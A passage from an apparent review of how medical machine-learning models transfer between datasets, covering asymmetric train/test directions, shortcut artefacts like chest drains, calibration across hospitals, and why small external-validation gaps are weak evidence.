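E(A→B) − E(B→A) = [T(A→B) − T(B→A)] + D

Subtracting one gap from the other counts the difficulty difference twice, and adding them removes it:

gap from A − gap from B = [T(A→B) − T(B→A)] + 2D

gap from A + gap from B = T(A→B) + T(B→A)

In the invented blood-pressure example, the errors were 5.0 mmHg for A→A, 5.2 for A→B, 7.0 for B→A and 4.0 for B→B. The transfer losses are 1.2 on B (5.2 − 4.0) and 2.0 on A (7.0 − 5.0), and D, the difference in difficulty, is −1.0 (4.0 − 5.0). The raw asymmetry is −1.8 (5.2 − 7.0), of which −0.8 comes from the difference in transfer losses and −1.0 from difficulty. The gap between internal and external error is 0.2 for the model trained on A and 3.0 for the model trained on B. The gaps add up to 3.2, the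 same as the two transfer losses, so both average 1.6 per direction.

In the migraine study, D is 0.106, and twice D accounts for the whole difference between the two gaps. The gaps add up to about 0.25, an average of nearly 0.13 per direction, which is a substantial loss for models that scored only 0.65 to 0.75 on their own patients.

The sum of the two transfer losses is a better summary than either loss alone, but it does not show which direction was worse. It can also be small when one loss is positive and the other is negative.

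### What makes one direction harder

A model can learn how an outcome varies only within the range of patients in its training data. Suppose dataset A covers ages 20 to 90 evenly and dataset B covers only ages 60 to 80. Average systolic blood pressure is 120 mmHg at every age up to 60 and then rises by 0.5 mmHg a year. A flexible model trained on A learns both the flat part and the rise, so its predictions are right on average at every age in B. A model trained on B learns only the rise. If it extends this line to younger patients, it predicts 100 mmHg for a 20-year-old, which is 20 mmHg too low. Its predictions for patients under 60 are too low by an average of 10 mmHg. These patients make up four-sevenths of A, so the average error across A is about 5.7 mmHg.

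The model from B fails on A because B covers too narrow a range of ages. It has learned no coincidences or artefacts, and it is right at every age in its training data. Comparing the model's AUROC on B with its AUROC on A can miss this problem. Patients of very different ages are usually easier to rank, so the model might score higher on A than on B and still do worse on A than a model trained there.

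Other causes produce different patterns in the four errors. These invented error rates are in per cent:

| Situation | A→A | A→B | B→B | B→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artefact predicts the disease only at A | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| A has many more patients than B | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| One label in ten at B is wrong | 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 |

The first row is the earlier example of the metal marker. Only the model trained at A relies on the marker, and its gap is 40 points. The model trained at B uses the shadow on the lung, which works equally well at both hospitals, so its gap is zero.

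In the second row, both datasets come from the same population, and the only difference is that the model from A was trained on more patients. Both gaps are zero, but the external errors differ by 6 points. The transfer loss on B is −6, meaning that the outside model has a lower error there than the local one. D is +6 even though B's patients are no harder to diagnose, because it uses the error of a poorly trained local model to measure their difficulty.

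The third row is the earlier example of faulty labels, which raise the apparent error of both models at B from 5% to 14%. The model from A therefore seems to get 9 points worse when it moves to B, and the model from B seems to get 9 points better when it moves to A. The same four error rates would appear if B's labels were perfect and its patients were harder to diagnose. In practice, faulty labels also tend to impair training, so the model from B would probably be somewhat worse on both datasets.

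Labels in the public X-ray collections are poor enough for this to matter. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with equal numbers of each diagnosis. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either collection. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35% and the other with 15%. These figures are not error rates for the whole collections, because the sample had a much higher proportion of difficult diagnoses than the collections do, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

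A broad training set does not help when the outcome depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care in each of four future periods. Trained on data from many institutions, the models had done very well on other patients from such institutions. They did much worse at one further hospital, although models built there with the same method and inputs did very well. Whether a child moves to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local protocols, and a model cannot learn one hospital's practices from the average of many others.

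### Why a distance between datasets has no direction

Researchers often measure how different two datasets are with a distance, which is the same from A to B as from B to A. The accuracy of a classifier that identifies which dataset an image came from is also a single number for the pair. Neither measure shows which dataset is better to train on.

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the problem with a square and a line segment. The points of dataset A are spread evenly over the square, and each point's label depends on whether it lies left or right of a vertical line through the middle. The points of dataset B follow the same labelling rule but all lie on a horizontal segment across the middle of the square. In medical terms, the horizontal position could be a blood marker and the vertical position age, so A would have patients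 of every age and B would have patients of only one age.

Suppose each model must separate the two labels with a straight line. A model trained on the square finds the vertical line, which also works on the segment. A model trained on the segment learns only where the boundary crosses it. Any slanted line through the centre classifies every point in B correctly, but a diagonal misclassifies a quarter of the square, and an almost horizontal line nearly half. More patients from B would not help, because none of them carries information about age.

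An older measure defines the distance between two datasets as the most that any two models' rate of disagreement differs between them. In this example the distance is 1, the maximum, in both directions, although transfer from the square to the segment is easy. Zhang and colleagues restrict the measure to models with a low error on the training dataset. The distance from the square to the segment is then 0, because models that do well on the square never disagree more often on the segment than on the square. The distance from the segment to the square is still 1, because two models can be perfect on the segment and disagree almost everywhere else.

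Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe direction with a transfer exponent. Their definition uses excess error, which is a model's error minus the lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve on that population. Write e_A(h) and e_B(h) for the excess errors of a model h on populations A and B. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from A to B if there is a constant C such that, for every model h of that type,

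C × e_A(h) ≥ e_B(h)^ρ

This limits the excess error at B. Suppose C is 1 and a model has an excess error of 1% at A. If ρ is 1, its excess error at B is at most 1%. If ρ is 2, it could be as high as 10%, because 0.1² = 0.01. To guarantee at most 1% at B when ρ is 2, the model would need an excess error of only 0.01% at A.

Training a model on dataset A and testing it on dataset B can give a different result from doing the reverse. Suppose the correct rule is a cut-off on a blood test. B's patients have evenly spread results, but A has very few patients just above the cut-off. A model trained on A can set the cut-off too high and misclassify only 1% of A's patients but 10% of B's. A model trained on B sees many patients near the cut-off and places it accurately, so it also classifies A's patients well.

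The exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. Data from A then reduce the error at B faster than the same amount of data from B would. This can happen when A has more patients close to the cut-off, or when its labels are cleaner. Their example of cleaner labels is training on controlled laboratory data for use on noisy real-world data. An outside model can therefore beat the local one without there being a mistake, even when the two training sets are equally large.

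The theory's main analysis assumes that the best model for A is also the best for B. An artefact or a changed relationship between predictors and outcome breaks this assumption and adds an error that more data from A cannot remove. The exponent depends on every possible model and on the full populations, so researchers cannot calculate it from four test results. The theory is useful here mainly because it shows that asymmetry is normal even when two datasets share the same correct rule and have perfect labels.

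### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

Testing across many datasets can separate the effect of a good training set from that of an easy test set, which testing between only two cannot do. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) used national household surveys of 68,856 children under five to predict anaemia from facts such as age, growth, household wealth and altitude. They trained four types of model on each of 16 countries separately and tested each model on the other 15, giving 240 directed pairs of countries for each type.

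Most AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.72, and transfer between two countries was not always equal in both directions. Some countries were consistently better to train on. Models from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia did comparatively well in many other countries, while those from Armenia and Jordan did badly in most, with some AUROCs for logistic regression as low as 0.40. Armenia's models were nevertheless among the best on their own population, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.76, so a high internal score did not reliably indicate how well a model would transfer.

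Armenia also had the smallest sample, 1,313 children, but size does not explain the whole pattern. Jordan was a poor source despite having 4,209 children, more than the 2,233 in Bolivia, which was a good source. Missing data do not explain the pattern either, because every record from all three countries lacked at least one predictor. Brima and colleagues suggest that the good sources have more varied causes of anaemia, including poor nutrition, infection and poverty. This is plausible, but they did not measure that variety separately from the results it is meant to explain.

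Altitude is a more concrete example of breadth. The definition of anaemia adjusts for altitude, which was an important predictor in mountainous countries such as Bolivia and Rwanda. It contributed little in the Gambia, Sierra Leone and Liberia, where nearly everyone lives at a similar low altitude. A model trained in the Gambia therefore has almost no data from which to learn the effect of altitude, which matters in Bolivia.

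Other countries were hard to predict whichever country supplied the training data. Brima and colleagues attribute this to features of the test country, including its data quality and causes of anaemia that the surveys do not record. A low external score can also reflect a real transfer loss, and their results include an example of each. LightGBM, a tree-based method, scored 0.584 in Liberia and 0.569 in Ghana when trained on the other 15 countries. When trained locally, it scored 0.596 in Liberia and 0.663 in Ghana. Liberia was hard to predict even with local training data, and the transfer loss there was only 0.012, compared with 0.094 in Ghana.

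The loss in Ghana almost disappeared with logistic regression, which scored 0.668 after training on the other 15 countries and 0.674 after training locally. The order was reversed in Bolivia, where logistic regression trained elsewhere scored 0.495, no better than chance, and LightGBM scored 0.658. Brima and colleagues describe the differences between types of model as small, which is fair for most countries but not for these two.

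*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports a more regular pattern in intensive care. Simpler models such as logistic regression transferred more reliably between a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns. The result in Bolivia is a reason not to treat this as a general rule. A simple model may extend a straight-line effect far beyond the range of its training data, as in the blood-pressure example.

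### Four intensive-care databases

Before the review of intensive-care models described earlier, its lead author worked on a direct test of transfer. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, used 311,400 stays from four databases: AUMCdb from Amsterdam, HiRID from Switzerland, and eICU and MIMIC from the United States. They trained networks to predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury, and tested each network on all four. These are the AUROCs for kidney injury within the next six hours, using a gated recurrent network, a type designed for measurements that arrive over time:

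| Trained on | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| HiRID | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |

The MIMIC model was practically as good as the local one in Amsterdam, with a transfer loss of 0.001, while the Amsterdam model was 0.110 behind the local one on MIMIC. The two databases were about equally difficult (D = 0.009), so nearly all of the asymmetry came from transfer. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried three types of network, and with each one the MIMIC model did better in Amsterdam than the Amsterdam model did on MIMIC. With a temporal convolutional network, the MIMIC model even beat the local model in Amsterdam, scoring 0.907 against 0.887.

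MIMIC's larger and more varied data can explain this without super-transfer. MIMIC had 27,509 stays with kidney injury, compared with 3,776 in Amsterdam. Amsterdam's patients were mostly surgical and MIMIC's mostly medical, but MIMIC still had more surgical stays than Amsterdam had stays of any kind. Rockenschaub and colleagues did not repeat the test with training sets of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from size and how much from variety.

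The gaps can be misleading, as they are for Amsterdam and HiRID. The Amsterdam model lost 0.240 on HiRID, about twice the 0.122 that the HiRID model lost in Amsterdam, but the transfer loss was 0.181 in both directions. The Amsterdam model looked twice as fragile only because HiRID was harder to predict.

Models transferred poorly between HiRID and all three other databases, whether HiRID was the training set or the test set. One plausible explanation is that HiRID records the outcome or the inputs differently. The definition of kidney injury depends partly on urine output, which HiRID records as a rate. For the other databases, the researchers had to calculate the rate from recorded volumes. They did not test whether this difference affected the results.

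The sepsis model trained on eICU had a higher AUROC on MIMIC (0.764) than on its own patients (0.741), but a model trained on MIMIC scored 0.816 there. The MIMIC model's AUROC fell to 0.697 on eICU, where the local model scored 0.741. Measured against the local model, the transfer losses are almost the same, at 0.052 on MIMIC and 0.044 on eICU. Rockenschaub and colleagues make the same point about this pair and recommend that researchers also train a model on the external dataset whenever it is large enough.

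They also trained on three databases together and tested on the fourth. For sepsis, the combined model beat every model trained on a single outside database, whichever database they held out. For kidney injury, it was worse than the best single-source model in all four cases. Adding hospitals to the training data therefore does not always improve a model for a particular target hospital, although a new hospital usually cannot know in advance which single source would suit it best.

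### Chest X-rays and the choice of network

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained one network on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested it on all four. These are the AUROCs, averaged over eight labels, seven of them abnormal findings and one "no finding":

| Trained on | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
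| ChestX-ray14 | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| PadChest | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

The CheXpert network did slightly better on PadChest than on its own test set, while the PadChest network lost 0.153 on CheXpert. Unlike in the migraine study, difficulty explains little of this difference, because D was only −0.026, while the transfer loss was 0.014 on PadChest and 0.128 on CheXpert.

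Pooch and colleagues suggest that PadChest had too few examples of each finding. Its training set contained 127 images with oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 163 with a collapsed lung, compared with 34,066 and 12,583 in CheXpert. The network trained on CheXpert was even better at detecting oedema in PadChest images than the network trained on PadChest, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.911, though only 44 of the test images showed oedema.

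Differences in label definitions may also explain the asymmetry. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) tested how well networks trained on one collection detected each finding in the others. To reduce noise, they averaged three networks per collection, each trained from a different random starting point. Performance transferred best for enlarged hearts, oedema and fluid around the lungs, and worst for infiltration, a vague term for abnormal shadowing.

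Cohen and colleagues argue that the collections use the same words for different things. More than half of the findings transfer well and the rest unevenly, which they think would be odd if scanners and image processing were the main problem. But the same pattern could also appear if subtle findings are more sensitive to changes in the image. Their evidence on pneumonia is more direct. The network trained on ChestX-ray14 did poorly on other collections, while networks trained on other collections did poorly on ChestX-ray14 but well elsewhere. When other readers relabelled some of the ChestX-ray14 images, their pneumonia labels hardly matched the original ones.

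A model trained on local data also learns the labelling mistakes in that data, which is why Cohen and colleagues warn against retraining models on a hospital's own data. An outside model can therefore show a transfer loss because it agrees less with the local labels, without being worse at detecting disease.

Rafferty and Rajan tested the same four collections with seven network designs. They trained each design once on each collection, always with the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. These are their AUROCs between CheXpert and PadChest, averaged over five diagnoses and "no finding":

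| Network | CheXpert→PadChest | PadChest→CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.590 | 0.642 |
| ResNet101 | 0.880 | 0.601 |
| ResNeXt101 | 0.543 | 0.593 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.766 | 0.646 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.612 | 0.533 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.611 | 0.533 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.869 | 0.566 |

With ResNet50, PadChest appears to be the better dataset to train on, but with ResNet101, a deeper network of the same family, CheXpert is better by 0.279. The internal tests did not reveal this reversal, because the two networks scored almost the same, with 0.828 and 0.816 on CheXpert and 0.941 and 0.943 on PadChest. The difficulty of each dataset was therefore nearly the same for both networks, and the reversal came from the transfer losses. From ResNet50 to ResNet101, the transfer loss fell from 0.351 to 0.063 on PadChest and rose from 0.186 to 0.215 on CheXpert.

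For five of the six pairs of collections, the better direction depended on the network. The exception was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, where CheXpert was the better training set for all seven networks. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network. That holds for some pairs, such as training on PadChest and testing on ChestX-ray14, where all seven AUROCs were between 0.806 and 0.830. But when the networks were trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, AUROCs ranged from 0.543 to 0.880, which is wider than the gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairs.

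Each network was trained only once, so the design itself may not have caused the reversal. ResNet50 might have done as well as ResNet101 with another seed. The small number of collapsed-lung images in PadChest (48 in total, about five of them in the test set) cannot explain the reversal, because the finding makes up only one-sixth of the average. Going from random to perfect ranking on it would raise the average by only about 0.08.

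The size of the falls in AUROC is another reason for caution. Averaged over all 12 directions, the AUROC fell by 0.25 in Rafferty and Rajan's study and by 0.06 in Pooch and colleagues' study, with largest falls of 0.46 and 0.15. The same software had labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, yet Rafferty and Rajan's networks scored between 0.498 and 0.582, close to chance, when trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert. Pooch and colleagues' network scored 0.763 in the same direction. The near-chance averages are also surprising because Rafferty and Rajan's tests included enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, two of the findings that transferred best in Cohen and colleagues' study.

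The hospitals were the same in both studies, so much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected images and trained the networks. Rafferty and Rajan kept only one view and discarded many images to balance the diagnoses, which left 14,180 from CheXpert, compared with 191,229 for Pooch and colleagues. Smaller training sets may have produced less stable networks, but neither study tested this. The fall in performance between the same two datasets can therefore differ from study to study.

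### What the better direction can establish

It is reasonable to conclude that one dataset is better to train on if the same direction gives better results across several networks and random seeds, and if the two directions differ in transfer loss as well as raw score. The kidney-injury results for MIMIC and Amsterdam come close to this standard, although they may simply reflect a difference in the number of patients. A difference found with only one network and one seed supports a conclusion only about the two models tested.

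The CheXpert network of Pooch and colleagues did nearly as well on PadChest as the network trained there, so the two datasets' labels and images must be at least partly compatible. The PadChest network's failure on CheXpert must therefore have some further cause, such as a lack of positive examples in its training data.

The better result of the two directions cannot show that the training recipe is safe to use on another dataset. In the marker example, a team that tested only from B to A would report a gap of zero. If it then used A's patients to train the model it meant to release, that model would depend on the marker and be wrong for half the patients at B.

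## Why a small difference in error is weak evidence

When a model does nearly as well on a second dataset as on the first, researchers often conclude that it will work elsewhere. In *Lung cancer classification and severity estimation using vision transformer-IPCNN*, Nithya and Vidhyapathi (2026) trained a network to detect lung cancer in CT scans. Its accuracy was 96.9% when they trained it on the LIDC-IDRI collection and tested it on another, LUNA16, and 95.9% when they swapped the two. They describe these results as "robust, reliable, and capable of generalizing effectively".

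Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, reach a similar conclusion about a model that uses brain scans to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy people. They repeatedly trained the model on four of their five datasets and tested it on the fifth. When tested on the Xiangya dataset, the model had a specificity of 86.11%, compared with 86.36% for a model trained on Xiangya alone. They took this small difference to mean that the model "adapts well to different datasets".

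Neither comparison measures the gap between one model's internal and external results. Nithya and Vidhyapathi compared the external results of two different models, tested on different patients. They also report an internal accuracy of 97.3% on LIDC-IDRI, which would make the first network's gap 0.4 points, but they give no internal result for LUNA16. Yuan and colleagues compared an outside model with a local one, so their figure is a transfer loss. The outside model was trained on 630 people and the local one on only about 114, which may have hidden a larger loss.

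Yuan and colleagues' figure is also a single measure from one of five runs. They acknowledge that performance fell across datasets, by up to 5% on most measures. The local results match a test on only 29 people, in which the model correctly classified 19 of the 22 healthy people. One more mistake among those 22 would have lowered the specificity from 86.4% to 81.8%.

The lung-cancer result has a more basic problem, because some test patients were probably also in the training data. LUNA16's organisers selected its 888 scans from LIDC-IDRI, and Nithya and Vidhyapathi do not describe removing the shared scans. Their figures also don't fit the test set they describe. With 306 cancer patients among the 445 from LUNA16, the reported sensitivity and specificity would give a precision (the share of positive results that are correct) of 98.3%, but they report 96.5%.

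A team could avoid all these mistakes, measure the gap precisely and still learn less from a small one than either paper assumes.

### What a small gap counts against

The inference does have some force. Take the earlier example of a metal marker that is right for 90% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, and a shadow on the lung that is right for 80% at both. Suppose a network decides a share r of patients, chosen at random, by the marker and the rest by the shadow. Then

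accuracy at A = 0.9r + 0.8(1 − r)

accuracy at B = 0.5r + 0.8(1 − r)

gap = (0.9 − 0.5) × r = 0.4r

If the gap is only 2 percentage points, r is 5%, so the network hardly uses the marker. A small gap is therefore good evidence against heavy reliance on an artefact that works at A and fails at B. The COVID-19 classifiers of DeGrave and colleagues relied on such artefacts and lost half their performance on the second dataset.

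But researchers usually do not know how much an artefact changes between hospitals. In this example, the gap is r multiplied by the fall in the marker's accuracy. If the marker is right for 86% of patients at B, the fall is only 4 points, and a network that uses the marker to classify half its patients also has a gap of 2 points. The researchers observe only the product, so they cannot tell whether the network relies slightly on an artefact that changes a lot or heavily on one that barely changes.

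### Models with little to lose

A model can also have a small gap because it was never much good. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, predicted the average systolic blood pressure of intensive-care patients over their stay. In one experiment they used only 16 inputs that both MIMIC-III and eICU record, including age, heart rate, temperature and creatinine. They trained on MIMIC-III and tested on both databases:

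| | MIMIC-III (internal) | eICU (external) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 15.27 mmHg | 17.32 mmHg |
| R² | 0.214 | −0.115 |

The R² shows that the model was useless on the new patients, even though its RMSE rose by a seemingly modest 13%.

Rearranging the formula for R² gives the spread of blood pressure in each database:

standard deviation = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

The standard deviation of blood pressure is 15.27/√0.786, or about 17.2 mmHg, in MIMIC-III and 17.32/√1.115, or about 16.4 mmHg, in eICU. Predicting eICU's average blood pressure for every patient, without using any of the 16 inputs, would therefore have given an RMSE of about 16.4 mmHg, lower than the model's 17.3.

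The RMSE rose so little because the model had little skill to lose. On MIMIC-III it reduced the error only from 17.2 mmHg, the result of always predicting the average, to 15.3. If a model loses all its skill on equally varied patients, and falls back to predicting their average, its RMSE is multiplied by 1/√(1 − R²):

| Internal R² | Rise in RMSE if all skill disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.214 | 13% |
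| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 216% |

A 13% rise in error would be minor for a model with an internal R² of 0.9, but it is about the rise we would expect if this model had lost all its predictive ability. Blood pressure also varied less in eICU, which made the rise look smaller. If R² had stayed at 0.214, the RMSE there would have fallen to about 14.5 mmHg.

Comparing the model with eICU's average is slightly unfair, because nobody working only with MIMIC-III data would know that average. A model can have a negative R² simply because its predictions are all too high or all too low. Here, adding a constant error of about 5.6 mmHg to a model with no skill would raise the RMSE from 16.4 to 17.3. Azam and Singh tried to correct such errors by rescaling the predictions with a straight line, but R² reached only 0.024. They describe fitting the line to MIMIC-III patients, and a line fitted to eICU patients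 might have done better.

Azam and Singh present the result as a failure and argue that the 16-input model transferred worse than one with 22 inputs, whose R² fell from 0.248 to −0.024. By RMSE, the 22-input model transferred worse, as its error rose by 26%, from 14.84 to 18.69 mmHg. The same formula gives an eICU standard deviation of 18.5 mmHg for the 22-input test and 16.4 mmHg for the 16-input test. The two tests therefore probably used different patients, so neither measure gives a fair comparison of the models.

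A small gap is also weak evidence in classification. A model with an AUROC of 0.60 can lose only 0.10 before it is no better than chance. A drop of 0.05 removes half of that model's advantage over chance, but only an eighth of the advantage of a model that starts at 0.90. With a rare disease, the error rate can be even less informative. If 5% of patients at each of two hospitals have the disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy has a 5% error rate at both, so the gap is zero.

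### Artefacts that both datasets share

As the marker example showed, an artefact with the same link to the disease at both hospitals leaves no gap. Running the test in both directions does not reveal it either. If radiographers at a third hospital, C, have the same habit as those at A, networks trained at A or C can learn to classify every patient by the marker, and all four errors are then 10%. Both gaps, both transfer losses and the difficulty difference are zero, so a reader cannot tell from the table that either network ignores the lungs.

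Hospitals often treat the same disease in the same way, for example by inserting a chest drain for a collapsed lung. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports that more than 70% of the collapsed-lung cases in one dataset had drains, and that a model's sensitivity fell by 13.2% on images without them.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) described how a single label often covers several distinct kinds of patient, so a good average can hide poor results for one of them. In one example, recounted in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, a model's AUROC on NIH images was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, but 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without.

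The follow-up experiments in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* show what drains can do to a gap. The researchers trained models on CheXpert and tested them on CheXpert and NIH images, changing only which patients with collapsed lungs they included. These are the average AUROCs for the largest training set, 24,000 images:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | CheXpert | NIH | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
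| All have drains | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.036 |
| Half have drains | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.066 |
| None have drains | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.112 |

A team that tested only on patients with drains would have found a gap of 0.036, but the gap was three times as large for patients without drains. It was also larger for patients without drains at each of the three smaller training-set sizes.

One explanation is that drains look much the same at both hospitals, so a model that recognises them at one can recognise them at the other. Another is that the smaller collapses that need no drain may be harder to recognise when the scanner changes. The models did not rely on drains alone. None of the patients without a collapsed lung had a drain, so a perfect drain detector would have scored 1 in the first row.

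Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, created a stronger version of the same shortcut. In their CheXpert training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the other patients did not. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.995 on a test group where everyone with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, and 0.226 on a group where this pattern was reversed. In about 77% of pairs in the reversed group, the network gave a higher risk to the patient with only a drain than to the patient with only a collapsed lung.

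Testing the network at a second hospital whose patients resembled the first group would have confirmed the score of 0.995. The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kina and Petersen kept only images that a drain detector classified with high confidence, and their test set had only 100 images. When they recalibrated the network's predictions separately for patients with and without drains, the AUROC was 0.73 in both groups. The network had therefore learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, but drains influenced its predictions more.

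Reducing a model's reliance on drains can improve its results at other hospitals. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had an AI coding agent develop two classifiers for collapsed lungs using NIH images. For one of them, a clinician warned the agent about drains, so it balanced the training images by drain status and penalised the network for encoding information about drains. On images without drains, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.898 in Nagoya, Japan, compared with 0.701 for the other. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the scores were 0.963 and 0.873. The agent also added general techniques against overfitting, so the reduced reliance on drains may not account for the whole improvement.

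DeGrave and colleagues found both dataset-specific and shared artefacts in the same COVID-19 models. The style of the left-right markers differed between datasets, but patient positioning separated positive from negative images in both. They also found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from outside the training dataset. If more men than women tested positive at both hospitals, a model could use sex to predict COVID-19 at either. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. Shared artefacts may explain some of the performance that remained on the second dataset, though the researchers did not measure how much.

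### Datasets that are alike

Even without a shared artefact, a small gap may mean only that the two hospitals are similar. Van Amsterdam argues that if both discrimination and calibration stay the same, this is a sign of a weak test and does not particularly count in the model's favour. By the argument described earlier, a new case mix should change a prognostic model's discrimination but not its calibration, and a diagnostic model's calibration but not its discrimination. If neither changes, the case mix was probably too similar to test the model's robustness. A change in one measure but not the other is stronger evidence of robustness.

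A model's AUROC and calibration can both stay stable across meaningfully different settings, because two changes in case mix can cancel out. Van Amsterdam's footnote shows this, so van Amsterdam's claim that stability in both measures proves the settings were not meaningfully different is too strong. In the earlier example of a correct prognostic model, half the patients at hospital A had a 20% risk of dying and half had an 80% risk, which gave an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose that at another hospital half have a 5% risk and half have a 56% risk. The average risk falls from 50% to about 31%, but the AUROC is still 0.80 and the model is still perfectly calibrated. Stability in both measures is therefore a reason to compare the patients directly, for instance with a membership model.

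In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of second dataset can matter. They predicted whether bowel cancer that had spread to the liver would return within five years of surgery. For patients treated with surgery alone, they trained models at each of five hospitals and tested them at the other four. They measured calibration error as the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk, so 0 is perfect.

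Models from Johns Hopkins Hospital had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. At Johns Hopkins, 22% of patients were alive without a recurrence after five years. The figure was similar in Rotterdam (25%) and Yokohama (24%), but it was 62% in Graz. A team with access only to Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported successful external validations on two continents.

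Across all 20 pairs of training and test hospitals, calibration tended to be worse when the patients and their outcomes were less alike. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and calibration error was 0.61, where 1 would mean the pairs fall in the same order on both. A much simpler measure, the difference in five-year recurrence-free survival, correlated with calibration error at 0.80.

Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model that has learned a high recurrence rate will tend to predict too many recurrences where the rate is low, unless its inputs explain the difference. Patients in Graz had fewer liver tumours than those at Johns Hopkins (an average of 1.1 compared with 2.9), and the models used this information. A correct prognostic model would have accounted for it and stayed calibrated. The large error in Graz therefore suggests that similar-looking patients had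 different risks there, perhaps because of their care or something the hospitals did not record.

Good calibration at a similar hospital doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. The model from Graz was well calibrated at Cleveland, another hospital with fairly few recurrences, but it predicted a risk between about 20% and 45% for nearly all patients. Bertsimas and colleagues weighed the benefit of treating patients whose cancer would return against the harm of treating the others. For most of the range they examined, using the model was hardly better than treating everyone.

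### Averages that hide disagreement

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but on different patients. Suppose a local model and an outside model are each wrong for 100 of the same 1,000 patients, so the transfer loss is zero. They agree on every patient if they are wrong for the same 100, but they give opposite answers for 200 patients if their mistakes do not overlap. In the second case, switching models would change those 200 diagnoses without changing overall accuracy.

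Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*, measured this kind of disagreement directly. They trained networks to score how ill a sepsis patient is in each hour, using only the rule that the stays of patients who died should receive higher total scores than the stays of survivors. They trained 20 networks on MIMIC-IV and 20 on patients from Emory Healthcare in Georgia. For each held-out patient they averaged the scores of each set of 20, then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages over that patient's hours:

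| | MIMIC-IV patients | Emory patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between the two hospitals' scores | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Same, between two halves of one hospital's networks | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Middle half of patients, between hospitals | 0.20 to 0.76 | 0.27 to 0.79 |
| Patients with a negative correlation | 14.2% | 12.7% |

For about one patient in seven or eight, the score from one hospital's model tended to rise when the score from the other's fell. A nurse using the score to judge whether such a patient was improving would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model produced it.

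The values near 0.9 are a generous standard for comparison because the two halves of a hospital's networks shared most of their training patients. Networks trained on entirely different patients from one hospital would probably agree less. A low correlation shows that the choice of training hospital can change a model's score for an individual, but it does not show which score was wrong.

A stable AUROC would not rule out such disagreement. At Emory, Zhu and colleagues compared their score with ordinary networks trained to predict death from each hour's data. The AUROCs were 0.765 and 0.768, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.43. On MIMIC-IV, the AUROCs were 0.791 and 0.789, and the correlation was 0.74. Each comparison was between two methods at one hospital, so neither measures transfer, but they show that a difference of only 0.002 or 0.003 in AUROC is weak evidence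 that two sets of scores agree.

In a two-way test, researchers already have both models' predictions for the same patients, so reporting how often the models disagree takes almost no extra work.

An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. If 20% of patients with a collapsed lung have no drain, and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 70% to 50% at a new hospital, overall sensitivity falls by only 4 points.

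### Cut-offs that stop working

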